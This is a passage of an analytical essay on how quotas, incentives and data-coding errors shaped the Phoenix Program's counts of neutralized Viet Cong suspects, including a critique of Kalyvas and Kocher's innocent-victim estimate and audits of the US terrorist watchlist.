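On 20 October the South Vietnamese government began a special campaign that was due to run until 15 February 1969. Every province received a quota, and the national goal rose to a "deliberately high" 3,000 a month. Six provinces met or exceeded their monthly quotas in the last ten days of October. The CIA found this encouraging, but the totals alone don't show whether local officials had finally acted on good leads they already had or had relabeled people who were already in jail.

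Monthly figures in the CIA's *Comments on the 6 October 1969 Paper Entitled 'The Phoenix Program'* (1969) show what happened to the count.

| Month | Total counted | Captured | District level or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1968 | 1,121 | 806 | 384 |
| October 1968 | 1,459 | 940 | 328 |
| November 1968 | 2,338 | 1,563 | 233 |
| December 1968 | 2,372 | 1,452 | 228 |
| January 1969 | 2,393 | 1,483 | 532 |
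| February 1969 | 1,230 | 624 | 190 |

The total more than doubled between September and December, while the number of higher-ranking people fell by two-fifths. We would expect this if officials were filling their quotas with village functionaries, or with people they described that way. However, the breakdown by rank leaves out about 260 people in each of November and December, so the pattern is only suggestive for those months. It disappears in January, when the higher-ranking total jumped even though the campaign was still running.

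The later goal was 1,800 a month, or 21,600 a year. The October 1969 memorandum defended it against critics within the government, arguing that a useful target has to exceed what people can already do because a goal based only on present ability would provide "little stimulus to progress". It put the results for January to August at 12,156, or 84 percent of the goal for those months, and cited this as evidence that the planners had judged the program's capabilities well. An attached paper conceded that the goals were highly arbitrary, "but not totally arbitrary".

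The memorandum's arithmetic is odd, since the monthly totals in its table add up to 13,333, which would be 93 percent of the goal. Its inference is a bigger problem. Results close to a target might show that the target was realistic, but padding also produces them, because an official who pads has no reason to go far beyond the required number. The CIA could not have told which had happened from the totals alone.

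### Deciding who counted

Phoenix did have a safeguard against meeting its goals with low-ranking people. Its directives sorted people in the communist movement into three classes, and only Classes A and B counted towards the goals. Class A included leading officials and party members. Class B included people who held important posts without belonging to the party. Class C included followers, such as ordinary guerrillas, people who paid taxes to the Viet Cong and people who merely lived in areas it controlled.

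American advisers enforced a similar distinction in 1968, when they rejected between 30 and 40 percent of the names sent in from the field. In October they rejected 766. Of these, 202 were guerrillas, 50 were soldiers and 514 had provided some service to the underground. The advisers thought 228 of this last group might have been members, but the reports did not describe their duties in enough detail.

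In *The Phoenix with an Eagle's Wings*, a master's thesis based on the program's archives and sympathetic to it, Rowley (2017) takes the rejection rate as evidence that staff tried to keep non-members out of the statistics. This seems fair, but the rate also means that roughly a third of field submissions did not meet the program's own definition. The advisers were mostly checking whether a report was specific, so an official who invented a convincing job title for a dead farmer could have got the report accepted. The historian Mark Moyar, who generally defends Phoenix's conduct, concluded that officials "failed to detect and reject many of the bogus reports".

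Relabeling the dead was particularly hard to catch. Phoenix counted losses from the underground no matter who had caused them, and the CIA argued that the cause, whether a police operation, a defection or even a natural death, made no difference to the program's effectiveness. This makes sense for estimating the enemy's strength. But it also meant that soldiers could add to the count by giving somebody they had killed in a firefight a title in the underground, which the dead person could not dispute.

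The writer Douglas Valentine, one of the program's harshest critics, describes a case in which officials reported civilians killed by an American air strike as neutralized members. Rowley replies that the case must have been unusual, because air strikes accounted for a tiny share of recorded neutralizations. That reply is weak, since an official willing to relabel the victims could also have left the air strike out of the record.

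Some results also went unreported. In October 1970 James Egger, a regional Phoenix coordinator, complained that units often failed to report members of the underground they had killed because nobody had a camera to photograph the body. Requiring a photograph would stop officials from inventing a corpse, but it would do little to establish whether the dead person had belonged to the underground.

### What the reforms changed

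In February 1969 the program applied stricter criteria for identifying members, which American and South Vietnamese authorities had both approved. The monthly count fell by almost half, from 2,393 to 1,230. Captures fell by 58 percent and killings by 31 percent, which is consistent with the old criteria having let in many doubtful prisoners. But the special campaign was due to end the same month, so nobody can say how much of the drop came from the new criteria and how much from easing the pressure. From March to August the count averaged about 1,600 a month, well below the campaign's level but above the roughly 1,200 typical of most of 1968.

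The next reform dealt with arrest and release. Until 1970 officials counted a suspect on capture. They were supposed to remove anyone who was later freed or sentenced to less than six months, but Rowley thinks the pressure to fill quotas probably took priority. Often they could not have made the correction anyway. In late 1968 the South Vietnamese government tried to find 127 captives of district rank or higher whom its forces had arrested in August and September. By early December it had located five of them, apparently by accident.

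With records this poor, one person could easily be counted twice. The CIA noted that both governments had received reports of suspects caught more than once after somehow getting free. Troops had become reluctant to take risks to capture such people alive a second time, so a careless release could also get the suspect killed.

From January 1970 a captive counted only after being sentenced to at least six months, and in May the program raised the minimum to a year. The yearly totals from the CIA briefing show the effect of these changes.

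| Year | Defected | Captured | Killed | Total | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 2,229 | 11,288 | 2,259 | 15,776 | 14 percent |
| 1969 | 4,832 | 8,515 | 6,187 | 19,534 | 32 percent |
| 1970 | 7,745 | 6,405 | 8,191 | 22,341 | 37 percent |
| 1971 | 5,621 | 5,012 | 7,057 | 17,690 | 40 percent |
| 1972 | 1,586 | 2,138 | 2,675 | 6,399 | 42 percent |

The number of captives fell by a quarter in 1970, as expected under the stricter rule for that category. But the program reported more defections and more deaths, so the overall total rose by 14 percent and ended the year slightly above the goal of 21,600.

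The sentencing rule also made Phoenix's count favor killings over captures, although its written policy preferred captures and defections because dead members could not be questioned. Most captives went before provincial security committees, which could detain them without a full trial. The average sentence was nine to twelve months, so many captives would not have met the one-year requirement. If four in ten received a long enough sentence, ten captures would add four people to the count, while ten killings would add ten.

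The rising share of deaths gives little reason to think that this rule changed what soldiers did, although the incentive was real. The largest increase came in 1969, before the rule existed. The rule also removed captives from the total, which raises the share killed even if nobody behaves differently. If the program had counted as many captives in 1970 as in 1969, the share killed would have been 33 or 34 percent, barely higher than the year before.

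They do weaken one common defense of the program. The 1973 briefing cited 1968 to show that the share of deaths was "quite low", and Rowley uses the same year's figures to argue that Phoenix was not an assassination campaign. The share that year was by far the lowest of the five. The briefing's better argument is that most of the dead were killed in combat, often while armed guards protected them. If this is right, it counts against the charge of assassination, but it also means that soldiers made many of the identifications after a battle, when a mistake was hard to detect.

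A third change set separate goals for high-ranking members, so that an area could not fill its whole quota with villagers. According to Rowley, the share at district level or higher rose from 13 percent in 1968 to about 25 percent in 1970. Better intelligence may explain much of this rise. But a separate goal for senior officials also creates a reason to list prisoners at a higher rank than they held, and we can't tell from a count by rank whether that happened.

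### Paying for results

Rewards gave informants a stake in producing results, just as quotas put pressure on officials to produce them. In December 1969 the American command introduced the Volunteer Informant Program, which paid people for information about the Viet Cong, the North Vietnamese army or the underground. It paid more for more valuable information, and only if the information led to a successful operation or a similar result. Rowley argues that this largely prevented corruption and false reports from the start.

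Payment by results would certainly have discouraged some fabrication, since an informant who sent soldiers to an empty house would presumably have earned nothing. But this protection depends on what the paying officer counts as success. If an informant names an innocent neighbor, the police arrest the neighbor at home, and an official records the arrest as a neutralization, the program counts the operation as a success. The informant gets the reward and the official gets closer to the quota, so neither benefits from discovering the mistake.

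A safer scheme would hold back part of the payment until somebody without a quota had checked the accusation. That would be slow, and an informant risking retaliation might reasonably refuse to wait. The service could instead pay at once and record how each informant's accusations turned out. Either approach requires keeping track of captives after their arrest, which Phoenix did badly in its early years.

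### The dispute over corruption

Phoenix's critics believed that quotas and bribery made each other worse. Vietnam Veterans Against the War, a campaign group, describes village officials rounding up peasants to meet monthly quotas, releasing those who could pay, and torturing and executing those who could not. The group adds that officials with personal vendettas could easily exceed their quotas. Donald Luce, who spent twelve years in Vietnam as an agricultural volunteer, argued that Phoenix staff could extort money from anyone by threatening to target them. Valentine similarly alleges that corrupt officials in the detention system held innocent people until they paid.

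The veterans' group overstates one point when it refers to quotas of enemy *dead*, since captives and defectors also counted. But the mechanism it describes is plausible, particularly before 1970. An official could arrest a farmer, report the capture, and then release him for a bribe while keeping the credit. The one-year rule should have discouraged this, because an official could no longer count a prisoner he released.

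Moyar and Dale Andradé, another historian of Phoenix, think the program's reputation was worse than its conduct, and both blame its name for attracting the press. Moyar points out that the number of civilian prisoners in South Vietnam fell from 45,000 to 41,000 between 1967 and 1970, which he takes as evidence against mass arrests. Rowley largely agrees and adds archival evidence that the authorities acted against corruption, which he thinks declined between 1968 and 1971. In 1968 the government removed 113 district and province chiefs for corruption. Early in 1969 Evan Parker, then the director of Phoenix, told Colby that pressure from the national level and the removal of corrupt officials had reduced the most blatant padding of reports.

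The prisoner figures are poor evidence on this question. They count people held at one time, so somebody who paid a bribe and left after two weeks would hardly affect them. South Vietnam's prisons were also almost full. The CIA put the total at 37,689 inmates for 38,700 places in November 1968, so the number of prisoners had little room to grow however many people the police arrested.

James Ward, a CIA officer in the Mekong Delta in 1967 and 1968, gave Moyar a more persuasive reason to doubt the worst accounts. Ward said that people regarded small payments from Viet Cong families as normal but would get upset if officials arrested innocent civilians and demanded large bribes, so such arrests were much less common. Local anger may have restrained some officials, but Ward was describing his own side's program, and people had less reason to complain publicly where the accused official also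 controlled the police.

Rowley's archival evidence suggests that the problem changed over time. By 1971 the main complaint in the Delta was that suspects were bribing officials to release them before trial. If those suspects were members, corruption was lowering the program's recall. It could also distort who remained in custody, since a well-connected organizer could probably raise a bribe more easily than a farmer arrested by mistake. As early as 1968, local authorities in one Delta province had blocked an operation against important suspects because of the suspects' supposed government connections.

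Rowley concludes that Phoenix probably did not cause or worsen corruption, because similar abuses existed before it. This goes further than the evidence allows, since a quota can make an existing abuse more common and no one has compared bribery in places with high and low quotas. The CIA acknowledged a "very real danger" that people would use Phoenix's information for political elimination. It said the program had not created that potential but had increased it by making the security forces more efficient.

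### More names and wrong names

The evidence that Phoenix's quotas raised the count is fairly good. The program averaged about 1,200 neutralizations a month from March to September 1968, and almost 2,400 from November to January, under the special quotas. That was still below the goal of 3,000, but few programs double their reported output in two months without some change in effort or reporting. The main complication is a large military offensive to bring villages under government control, which began on 1 November. More troops in the countryside would have produced more captives and defectors even without a quota.

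Evidence that the quotas made the count less accurate is harder to find. The program's critics collected examples of false reports, but these do not show whether errors became more common when targets rose. The advisers' rejection rate might have helped if they had published it for every month and province. A rise during the campaign would have suggested that officials were sending in weaker names, although the rate would not have included bad reports that the advisers failed to catch.

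Another possible measure is the share of neutralized people whom the program had already identified. In November 1969, only 16 percent of the people counted in Long An and Phu Yen provinces had been on a blacklist beforehand. Rowley gives 63 percent for 1970 and treats this as a major improvement. It probably was, because an official cannot invent the whole accusation after a battle or a sweep if the person already has a file. But this measure leaves out real members whom soldiers found by chance, and it may include innocent people who had been blacklisted for months after an informer denounced them.

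One can also compare the count with estimates of the underground's size. In December 1968 American intelligence estimated that the underground had about 82,000 members. Over the next three years Phoenix reported neutralizing almost 60,000 people, which would have left about 22,000 if nobody had joined or returned. The American command's estimate for December 1971 was 65,000, which leaves a gap of about 43,000 people to explain.

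Padding could explain part of the gap, but so could recruitment. The CIA noted in 1968 that most of the people counted held village or hamlet posts that the underground could easily refill. Some captives returned to their old work after release. The two estimates were also rough and may have defined members differently. The gap is too large for the neutralization total to represent a permanent reduction in the underground, but it does not show how many of the 60,000 were innocent.

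Andradé suggests judging Phoenix by how much effort Hanoi put into denouncing it, and Rowley cites communist documents and former members who described serious losses. This is good evidence that the program hurt the underground, and RAND also credits it with positive contributions, though with substantial political harm to the United States. But the reported results could still have been heavily padded. In the district described at the start of this section, the party lost 600 members and would have had good reason to denounce the police, regardless of who the other 400 people were.

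## What the Phoenix database does and does not show

Phoenix's totals can't show how many of the people it neutralized belonged to the underground. Records on individuals might show this, and those from the program's last two and a half years survive. According to the National Archives' *Electronic Records Relating to the Vietnam War*, a guide to the military's old computer files, the database documents suspected Viet Cong members and "the countermeasures taken against each suspect".

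The Phoenix database covers July 1970 to December 1972 and has records on about 73,700 people, with up to 45 facts on each. Clerks in district and province offices filled in worksheets from dossiers and reports. The National Police then punched the answers onto cards and loaded them onto magnetic tape with an IBM mainframe. Almost half of the cells are blank, and the reason many of them are blank matters a great deal.

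### Two worksheets

Douglass worked out from the instructions for an earlier version of the system that the clerks used two worksheets. They filled in a biographical record for a suspect who was still free, and a neutralization record for someone whom government forces had killed or captured, or who had defected.

| Type of record | People | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Biographical | 25,638 | Birthplace, address, photograph, arrest order, whether the suspect was "confirmed" |
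| Neutralization | 48,074 | Date and place, the force responsible, how it identified the person, any sentence or release |

One neutralization record is for To Van Xiem, a farmer from North Vietnam who had been a full party member since 1951. He defected in March 1971, citing hardship and short rations. He was not on any blacklist, and the program identified him from his own confession. Clerks entered him in the database four days later. His interrogation eventually produced a 30-page report that named 52 other people.

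Xiem is in the database because he defected. Most of the others who were neutralized are also there because they were neutralized, whereas suspects still at large appear only if someone typed up their dossiers. About two-thirds of the people in the database were neutralized, but that doesn't mean a suspect had a two-thirds chance of it, because this selection makes neutralization look more common than it was.

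### The estimate of 38 innocents per agent

In *How "Free" Is Free Riding in Civil Wars?*, Kalyvas and Kocher (2007) used the database to ask whether joining a rebellion is as dangerous as scholars assume. Theorists had long wondered why anybody joins, since a rebel risks death for benefits that everyone will share. Kalyvas and Kocher suspected that staying out could be just as risky.

Kalyvas and Kocher used the "confirmed" field as their evidence. From the beginning of 1971, the program marked suspects as confirmed if three independent sources, or one "irrefutable" source, had identified them. Kalyvas and Kocher did not know what the program accepted as a source or how it judged independence. They compared what had happened to confirmed and unconfirmed suspects since January 1971.

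| Outcome | Confirmed | Unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Killed | 366 | 10,341 |
| Captured | 109 | 16,392 |
| Defected | 17 | 7,801 |
| At large | 7,587 | 16,355 |
| Total | 8,079 | 50,889 |
| Killed or captured | 5.9 percent | 52.5 percent |

People with weak evidence against them seemed to be about nine times as likely to end up dead or captured as people with strong evidence against them. Kalyvas and Kocher argued that this was because real agents had an organization to hide them, while innocent people slept at home, unaware that anyone was looking for them. The same reasoning explained why hardly any confirmed suspects defected, since committed agents would be the last to give up.

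To turn this into a number of innocent victims, they made three assumptions. First, everyone on the list was either an agent or an innocent. Second, agents all faced one risk of being killed or captured and innocents all faced another, whether or not the program had confirmed them. Suppose the confirmed group contains *A*₁ agents and *I*₁ innocents, the unconfirmed group contains *A*₂ and *I*₂, and the two risks are *p* for agents and *r* for innocents. Then:

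*A*₁ + *I*₁ = 8,079

*A*₂ + *I*₂ = 50,889

*pA*₁ + *rI*₁ = 475

*pA*₂ + *rI*₂ = 26,733

The third assumption concerns the makeup of the groups. The odds of being killed or captured, as opposed to still being at large, were about 26 times as high among the unconfirmed. Kalyvas and Kocher assumed that the odds of being innocent were also about 26 times as high:

(*I*₂ ÷ *A*₂) ÷ (*I*₁ ÷ *A*₁) ≈ 26

That makes five equations with six unknowns, so there is a range of solutions.

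| | Fewest innocent victims | Middle solution | Most innocent victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to an agent | 2.1 percent | 1.2 percent | almost zero |
| Risk to an innocent | 99.9 percent | 85.6 percent | 76.1 percent |
| Innocents killed or captured | 26,519 | 26,864 | 27,207 |
| Agents killed or captured | 689 | 344 | 1 |

The first column gives the estimate of at least 38 innocent victims for every real agent, and the middle solution gives 78. When Kalyvas and Kocher let the ratio of 26 vary between about 21 and 31, the minimum fell to 30.

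The third assumption is much stronger than it looks. Suppose one group is 80 percent innocent and another is 20 percent innocent, so the odds of innocence differ by a factor of 16. If the police catch 60 percent of innocents and 30 percent of agents, they catch 54 percent of the first group and 36 percent of the second, and the odds of being caught differ only by a factor of about 2. The two factors match only if the police catch practically every innocent and practically no agents, so assuming that they match comes close to assuming the conclusion.

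The results are also hard to reconcile. When Kalyvas and Kocher ran the model again for deaths alone, they got a minimum of about 4.7 innocents killed per agent, and the middle solution had 948 agents killed. But the middle solution for deaths and captures combined has only 344 agents. And if Phoenix caught no more than 689 agents in 1971 and 1972, it is hard to see why communist documents and former members described serious losses.

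Dropping the third assumption would not have vindicated the program, though. If the second assumption holds and innocents were easier to catch, a gap between 6 and 53 percent still implies about 13 innocent victims per agent. The conclusion depends mainly on whether the gap was real.

### The objections they considered

Kalyvas and Kocher discussed two other explanations for the gap, one of which was rank. Senior agents might have been both better known to the program and better protected. If so, the confirmed group would have escaped because its members were senior, and the unconfirmed dead could have been genuine but junior members. They replied that an organization able to protect its leaders should also have been able to hide their names. They also found that the gap remained when they compared people of similar party status or level of responsibility. About 40 percent of each group were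 supposedly party members.

The other was that everyone might have entered the database unconfirmed, and only those who stayed free long enough attracted three reports. Kalyvas and Kocher admitted they couldn't rule this out, because the database gave no dates for entry or confirmation. But the program had updated captives' files 1.3 times on average, against 0.6 times for people at large, so it was evidently still collecting information on captives. If extra time led to confirmation, captives should have been confirmed more often than the dead, but they were confirmed less often. The monthly rates for the two groups also stayed far apart until the end.

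Kalyvas and Kocher's tests were sensible for the explanations they had thought of, but a footnote contained a clue to another. The database had a current address for nearly 64 percent of confirmed suspects and less than 1 percent of unconfirmed suspects, and arrest warrants showed a similar pattern. They took this as a sign that the program had put more effort into finding confirmed suspects, which made those suspects' escape even more striking.

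### Blanks that became "No"

The gap came from the file conversion that turned blank fields into "No". Douglass found that the worksheet for neutralization records had no question about confirmation. The original computer stored the field as a 1 or a 0, so a 0 could mean either that the program had not confirmed the suspect or that the worksheet had not included the question. After the conversion, everyone with a neutralization record appeared to be an unconfirmed suspect, including Xiem, who had spent twenty years in the party.

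The error is easy to miss because nothing in the converted file looks wrong. Douglass examined which fields were blank instead of the answers in them. One algorithm sorted the records and the fields into groups that tended to be blank together, and it separated the two worksheets without any prior information about them. A second algorithm learned to distinguish real records from scrambled ones, which it could do only by learning which fields helped to predict each other. The "confirmed" field was closely related to other dossier paperwork, such as addresses, photographs and arrest orders, but not to the facts about how the program caught people.

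This also undermines the answers to the objections. Captives' files probably had more updates because clerks came back to record sentences and releases, not because new evidence of guilt had arrived. The monthly rates never converged because clerks recorded each month's new captives and dead on a form with no way to mark them as confirmed. They recorded defectors like Xiem on the same form, so the near-absence of confirmed defectors is not evidence of commitment.

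Neither paper compares confirmed suspects with the other people who had biographical records, but their published totals allow a rough calculation.

| People with biographical records | Number | Later killed, captured or defected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 8,079 | 492 | 6.1 percent |
| All others | about 17,560 | about 1,200 | about 7 percent |
| Total | 25,638 | about 1,700 | 6.6 percent |

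With defectors included, the original table shows that 6 percent of confirmed suspects were neutralized, compared with 68 percent of unconfirmed ones. Among people with the same kind of record, the gap is less than one percentage point. Even that gap may exist only because the totals cover slightly different periods. Some of the 1,200 probably left the list in late 1970, before the program started marking anyone as confirmed.

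The 6.6 percent is not a reliable measure of the risk to a known suspect either. Douglass suspected that some of the updated files were coding errors. Around 20,000 of the people killed or captured, more than half, had been on a blacklist beforehand, yet clerks updated only about 1,700 biographical records. Many of those on blacklists may never have had an electronic file. But a clerk could also have filled in a new neutralization worksheet for someone who already had a file, leaving the same person in the database twice, once as dead and once as at large.

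Kalyvas and Kocher's model is almost uninformative with the corrected figures. If confirmed and unconfirmed suspects were caught at nearly the same rate, either agents and innocents faced similar risks or confirmation did little to separate them, and the figures are consistent with both. There is no information about confirmation for the other 48,074 people. The estimate of 38 to 1 should be dropped, and no corrected ratio can replace it.

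Two simpler statistics must also be discarded. In *Fog of War*, a short piece for general readers, Kalyvas and Kocher wrote that only about 10 percent of the program's targets, and less than 3 percent of those it killed, were confirmed. Among the people whose worksheet included the question about confirmation, the program had confirmed almost a third. The percentage for those killed is unknown.

Kalyvas and Kocher presumably knew about the correction, since Douglass thanks them both for comments, but neither seems to have published a reply. Readers of the original article could easily miss the correction because it appeared in Douglass's chapter of an edited book on the economics of mass atrocities. The correction does not affect the article's separate evidence from the Greek civil war, where Kalyvas and Kocher counted the dead in one region and found that civilian men of military age had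 died at about the same rate as fighters.

### What the records still show

The neutralization records remain useful for questions that don't involve the suspects at large. Of the 49,756 people neutralized, government forces captured 45 percent and killed 31 percent, while 24 percent defected. Douglass concludes that Phoenix was not mainly an assassination program.

The official totals give a higher share killed than the database does, about 39 percent for the same period if half of the 1970 results came in the second half of that year. Both sources record a similar number of deaths, but the database has roughly twice as many captures, probably because the official count left out captives who had not received a long enough sentence. A historian could therefore put the share killed at either a third or two-fifths, depending on which captures ought to count.

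Most of the people neutralized were not important. About a fifth worked at district level or higher, about a fifth were full party members, and half held lower-priority support positions. These figures alone don't show that Phoenix failed, because any underground has more village tax collectors than provincial leaders. Without knowing how many people held each kind of post, nobody can say whether Phoenix caught fewer leaders than chance would predict.

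The program was supposed to go after named individuals, but where the record gives the type of target, only 28 percent of the people neutralized had been the specific target of an operation. Leaving out defectors, who gave themselves up, raises this to about 31 percent. The rest were people whom soldiers or police came across in sweeps, ambushes and fighting, though some had been on a blacklist. Specific targets were more likely to be killed, at 43 percent against 31 percent for everyone else.

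The records also show how the program established who each person was.

| How the program identified the person | People | Killed | Captured | Defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent or informer | 16,296 | 37 percent | 56 percent | 7 percent |
| Confession | 11,633 | 7 percent | 42 percent | 52 percent |
| The program's own register of the underground | 9,942 | 50 percent | 41 percent | 9 percent |
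| Captured document | 4,428 | 44 percent | 45 percent | 11 percent |
| Other | 7,249 | 22 percent | 31 percent | 47 percent |

Informers and confessions account for 56 percent of the identifications. About half of the confessions came from defectors, who had less reason than prisoners to invent a role in the underground. Defectors hoping for good treatment might still have exaggerated their role. Informers identified about 41 percent of captives, and another 22 percent were identified through confessions. The records don't show whether a confession was coerced.

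Officials used captured documents to identify only 9 percent of the people neutralized, though these documents are probably the best evidence in the table. A match with the program's register may be weaker evidence than it sounds, because somebody had to enter the name first, quite possibly on an informer's word. The field records only how officials finally identified a person, so it doesn't show why they first suspected that person.

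The Phoenix database lists about 800 people as killed and also as identified through a confession. Another prisoner may have named them while confessing, or they may have died after being questioned. A clerk could also have chosen the wrong code.

Among those neutralized, about 40 percent of the men and 7 percent of the women were killed. Men were more likely to be armed, which may explain much of the difference. But soldiers could also more plausibly claim a dead man than a dead woman as a member of the underground, and such claims would produce the same pattern in the database.

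Local militias and the Special Police carried out two-thirds of the killings and captures. The Regional Forces, a militia that guarded roads and districts, carried out 38 percent, and the village-level Popular Forces and the Special Police carried out the rest of that share. The Provincial Reconnaissance Units, which were set up for Phoenix and produced the most neutralizations per fighter, accounted for about 8 percent. US forces accounted for about 2 percent, although they had their own reporting channels and may have left many cases out.

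### Douglass's typology

Douglass summarized the data with multiple correspondence analysis, which places categories close together on a map when they tend to occur in the same records. Two dimensions accounted for 74 percent of the variation among suspects. The first was the suspect's priority to the government, which ranged from previously unknown helpers whom soldiers had picked up in sweeps to full party members on the most-wanted list, most of whom were still free. The second was the severity of the outcome, from defection through capture to death.

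The first dimension probably reflects the worksheets again in part, since being at large contributed most to it. Douglass removed blanks and purely administrative fields to limit this problem. The analysis also gave a similar result for killings and captures alone, where nobody was at large. In that subset, the second dimension separated operations by local forces against people the program already knew about from operations by regular troops who reported their results to Phoenix afterwards.

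Douglass checked the map against the suspects' supposed jobs, which the program had coded into 485 positions. Jobs with similar functions ended up near each other. For example, members of guerrilla units and military committees were more likely to have been killed, while couriers and supply workers were more likely to have been captured. Douglass writes that if people faked the data, they did so in a "consistent and creative way".

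This is good evidence that clerks did not fill in the forms at random. It is much weaker evidence against padding, because plausible false reports would show the same pattern as true ones. Soldiers who relabeled a dead farmer would naturally list him as a guerrilla rather than a bookkeeper, and thousands of such reports would strengthen the link between jobs and outcomes.

### The missing answer

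Douglass also concludes that the government targeted many suspects with "verifiable" links to the underground. That may well be true, but the links can't be verified from the database, which records what officials believed. Neither worksheet had a box for recording that a suspect turned out to be innocent, and for 40 percent of the suspects, officials did not know whether the person belonged to the party.

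The closest thing the database has to a check on whether suspects were guilty is its set of fields on sentencing and release, which Douglass left for later work. Somebody could work out how many captives the authorities released, how soon, and whether informers had identified more of them than captured documents had, though suspects who were killed have no release records. The result would still be hard to interpret, because guilty prisoners could bribe their way out and a committee could give an innocent one two years without a proper trial.

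A better check would match more records with evidence from outside the database, as Douglass did with Xiem's interrogation report. The public version hides personal identifiers, so researchers would have to compare birthplaces, dates and jobs by hand. Defectors and important prisoners would be the easiest to match because they left the longest reports, whereas a farmer killed at night and identified by one informer probably left nothing to compare.

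## Audits, removals and appeals

Historians using the Phoenix database can't question the suspects or open most of the files. Auditors of a list still in use could in principle do much more, but they have mostly compared one set of records with another, which limits the mistakes they can find.

| What is wrong | What an auditor has to compare | Example from the US terrorist watchlist |
|---|---|---|
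| Clerical error | One database with another | A man listed over a lost or stolen passport appeared in a second database as a woman who belonged to a terrorist group |
| Missing justification | The entry with the file behind it | FBI headquarters could not explain why it had listed somebody |
| Outdated entry | The entry with the current state of the case | The listed person had died |
| Person who never belonged | The accusation with the truth | None: the auditors did not test for this |

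Only the last comparison measures a list's precision, and it requires ground truth. An innocent person's entry can have correctly spelled names, a thick file and an open investigation.

### Comparing databases

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Terrorist Screening Center* (2005) first tested the new merged watchlist for clerical errors by looking for 59 records from an FBI file and 51 from a database of international terrorists. The main version of the watchlist lacked eight of the FBI records and three of the others. Two of the missing FBI records were in a daily update that had not been sent because the employee who normally did it was out of the office. Details also conflicted in five of the FBI records and 12 of the others.

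The auditors then searched for 39 publicly known terrorists and found 37 of them in both versions of the watchlist. This is reassuring about famous names, but it is weak evidence of the list's recall for people who have never been in the news.

More worryingly, at least 31,954 records described someone as armed and dangerous but gave police the lowest level of instructions. In a smaller set of records, the auditors traced this mismatch to an FBI program that assigned the descriptions automatically. The FBI and the screening center had understood the rule in opposite ways, so the program labeled people "armed and dangerous" *because* their instructions were at the lowest level. As with the blanks that became "No" in the Phoenix database, software had added a description of a person that no officer had reported.

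Two years later the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General tested 105 records that had already been through the center's routine quality checks, and reported that 38 percent still contained errors or inconsistencies. In 35 of the records, identifying details differed between databases, and five had the wrong handling instructions. A record whose details matched everywhere would have passed even if the person did not belong on the watchlist, so the 38 percent figure does not measure how many people were wrongly listed.

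The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General also explained that the auditors selected records by judgment, so the sample was not meant to represent the whole list. One group consisted of 51 records that the center's staff had already flagged for problems such as missing or outdated information. Other records came from recent FBI nominations and from encounters with listed people. If many of the 105 came from the flagged group, the error rate for the whole list could have been much lower.

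The auditors found almost no errors in another 15 records, which staff had examined in special projects, probably because staff put more effort into these than into routine checks. In the routine checks, some analysts read all the supporting documents while others relied on summaries, and the center gave analysts only a few days of training before they worked alone.

The largest of these projects was the review of the No Fly List. In July 2006 officials received new guidance on how to apply the list's criteria, and the center then reviewed all 71,872 records. By the end of January 2007 it had concluded that the list should contain only 34,230. It recommended moving more than 22,000 records to the milder Selectee List and found that another 5,086 did not need to be on either list. The reviewers had decided that the evidence did not justify a flight ban, but they had not established that these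 people were innocent.

### What complaints reveal

The center also found bad records through travelers' complaints. It received 438 complaints between January 2005 and February 2007 and closed 388 of them. It concluded that 45 percent of the watchlist records involved needed to be changed or deleted.

This figure cannot describe the whole list either, because people who don't belong on it are more likely to complain. Suppose a list of 100,000 people includes 10,000 who don't belong. If 1 percent of them complain and 0.1 percent of the others do, the service receives 100 complaints from people who don't belong and 90 from people who do. More than half of the complaints would be justified, although only a tenth of the entries were wrong. The center's figure also combined deletions with corrections, and some of the changes may have coincided with routine updates.

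Still, these complaints were an easy way to find records worth checking. The Inspector General also recommended reviewing the records that screeners matched most often, without waiting for complaints. This would help people who are repeatedly stopped at airports because they share a name with a listed person. It would do less for someone whose incorrect entry mainly affects a visa application.

### Names that stayed after the case closed

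The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Department of Justice Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Processes* (2008), which drew on interviews with more than 100 officials, found that the National Counterterrorism Center had been treating some shared intelligence as nominations. The center had created watchlist records and credited them to the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the US office that works with Interpol. These agencies did not know about the practice and so were not checking whether the entries were still justified, which could leave an entry with nobody responsible for it.

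Officials also told the auditors that FBI agents often closed an investigation without asking for the person's removal. In the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices* (2009), the auditors measured this by sampling 216 terrorism investigations that the FBI's offices in Los Angeles, Miami and Minneapolis had opened or closed between late 2005 and early 2008.

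| Test | Cases tested | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Did the FBI nominate everyone it should have? | 216 | 32 (15 percent) |
| Did it complete nominations on time? | 95 | 74 (78 percent) |
| Did agents add new identifying details? | 12 | 8 (67 percent) |
| Did it remove people on time after closing a case? | 85 | 61 removed late (72 percent), 7 not removed (8 percent) |

These numbers come from three field offices, and the test of new details covered only 12 cases. Even if those 12 were a random sample, the true failure rate could plausibly be from about 35 to 90 percent.

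The late removals took 60 days on average. Nine people who should have been off the list had 13 encounters with screeners while awaiting removal, and at least six of these encounters delayed their travel. The FBI had given its field offices ten working days to nominate somebody but had set no deadline for removals, so the auditors applied the nomination deadline to removals in their test. The FBI introduced a ten-day rule for removal forms in August 2008.

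Agents were often confused about the procedure. Some thought they had to wait for headquarters to approve the closure of a case before sending the removal form, while others sent both requests together. The Los Angeles Times' *FBI terrorist watch list errors cited* gave more examples from the audit. One agent thought the subjects of her two cases had come off the list before she took over, and another said he must have forgotten the form. Headquarters was responsible for more of the delays than the field offices were. It alone was responsible in 30 of the 61 cases, the field offices alone in five, and both in the other 26.

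The auditors found much longer delays among records whose case codes were outdated or had nothing to do with terrorism. At the three field offices, these records covered 101 people. The FBI could justify keeping 39 of them on the list. It removed 59 because it had closed the investigation or could not justify the listing. Those 59 had stayed on the list for an average of 1,112 days after their cases closed. Two were dead, and ten had been through a total of 49 encounters with screeners during that time.

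Nearly 24,000 of the 68,669 identities credited to the FBI, or 35 percent, had codes like these. A record with an old code could belong to somebody the FBI was still investigating, as many of the 39 did, so the ACLU's *FBI Inspector General Reports 35 Percent Error Rate On Terror Watchlist* was wrong to treat 35 percent as the list's error rate. If the 101 people were typical, about 58 percent of the oddly coded records lacked a justification, or about 20 percent of the FBI's total. That would still be a bad result, but most of the problem would be outdated entries, and the audit doesn't show how many of these people had ever been involved in terrorism.

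### Fifty thousand detainees

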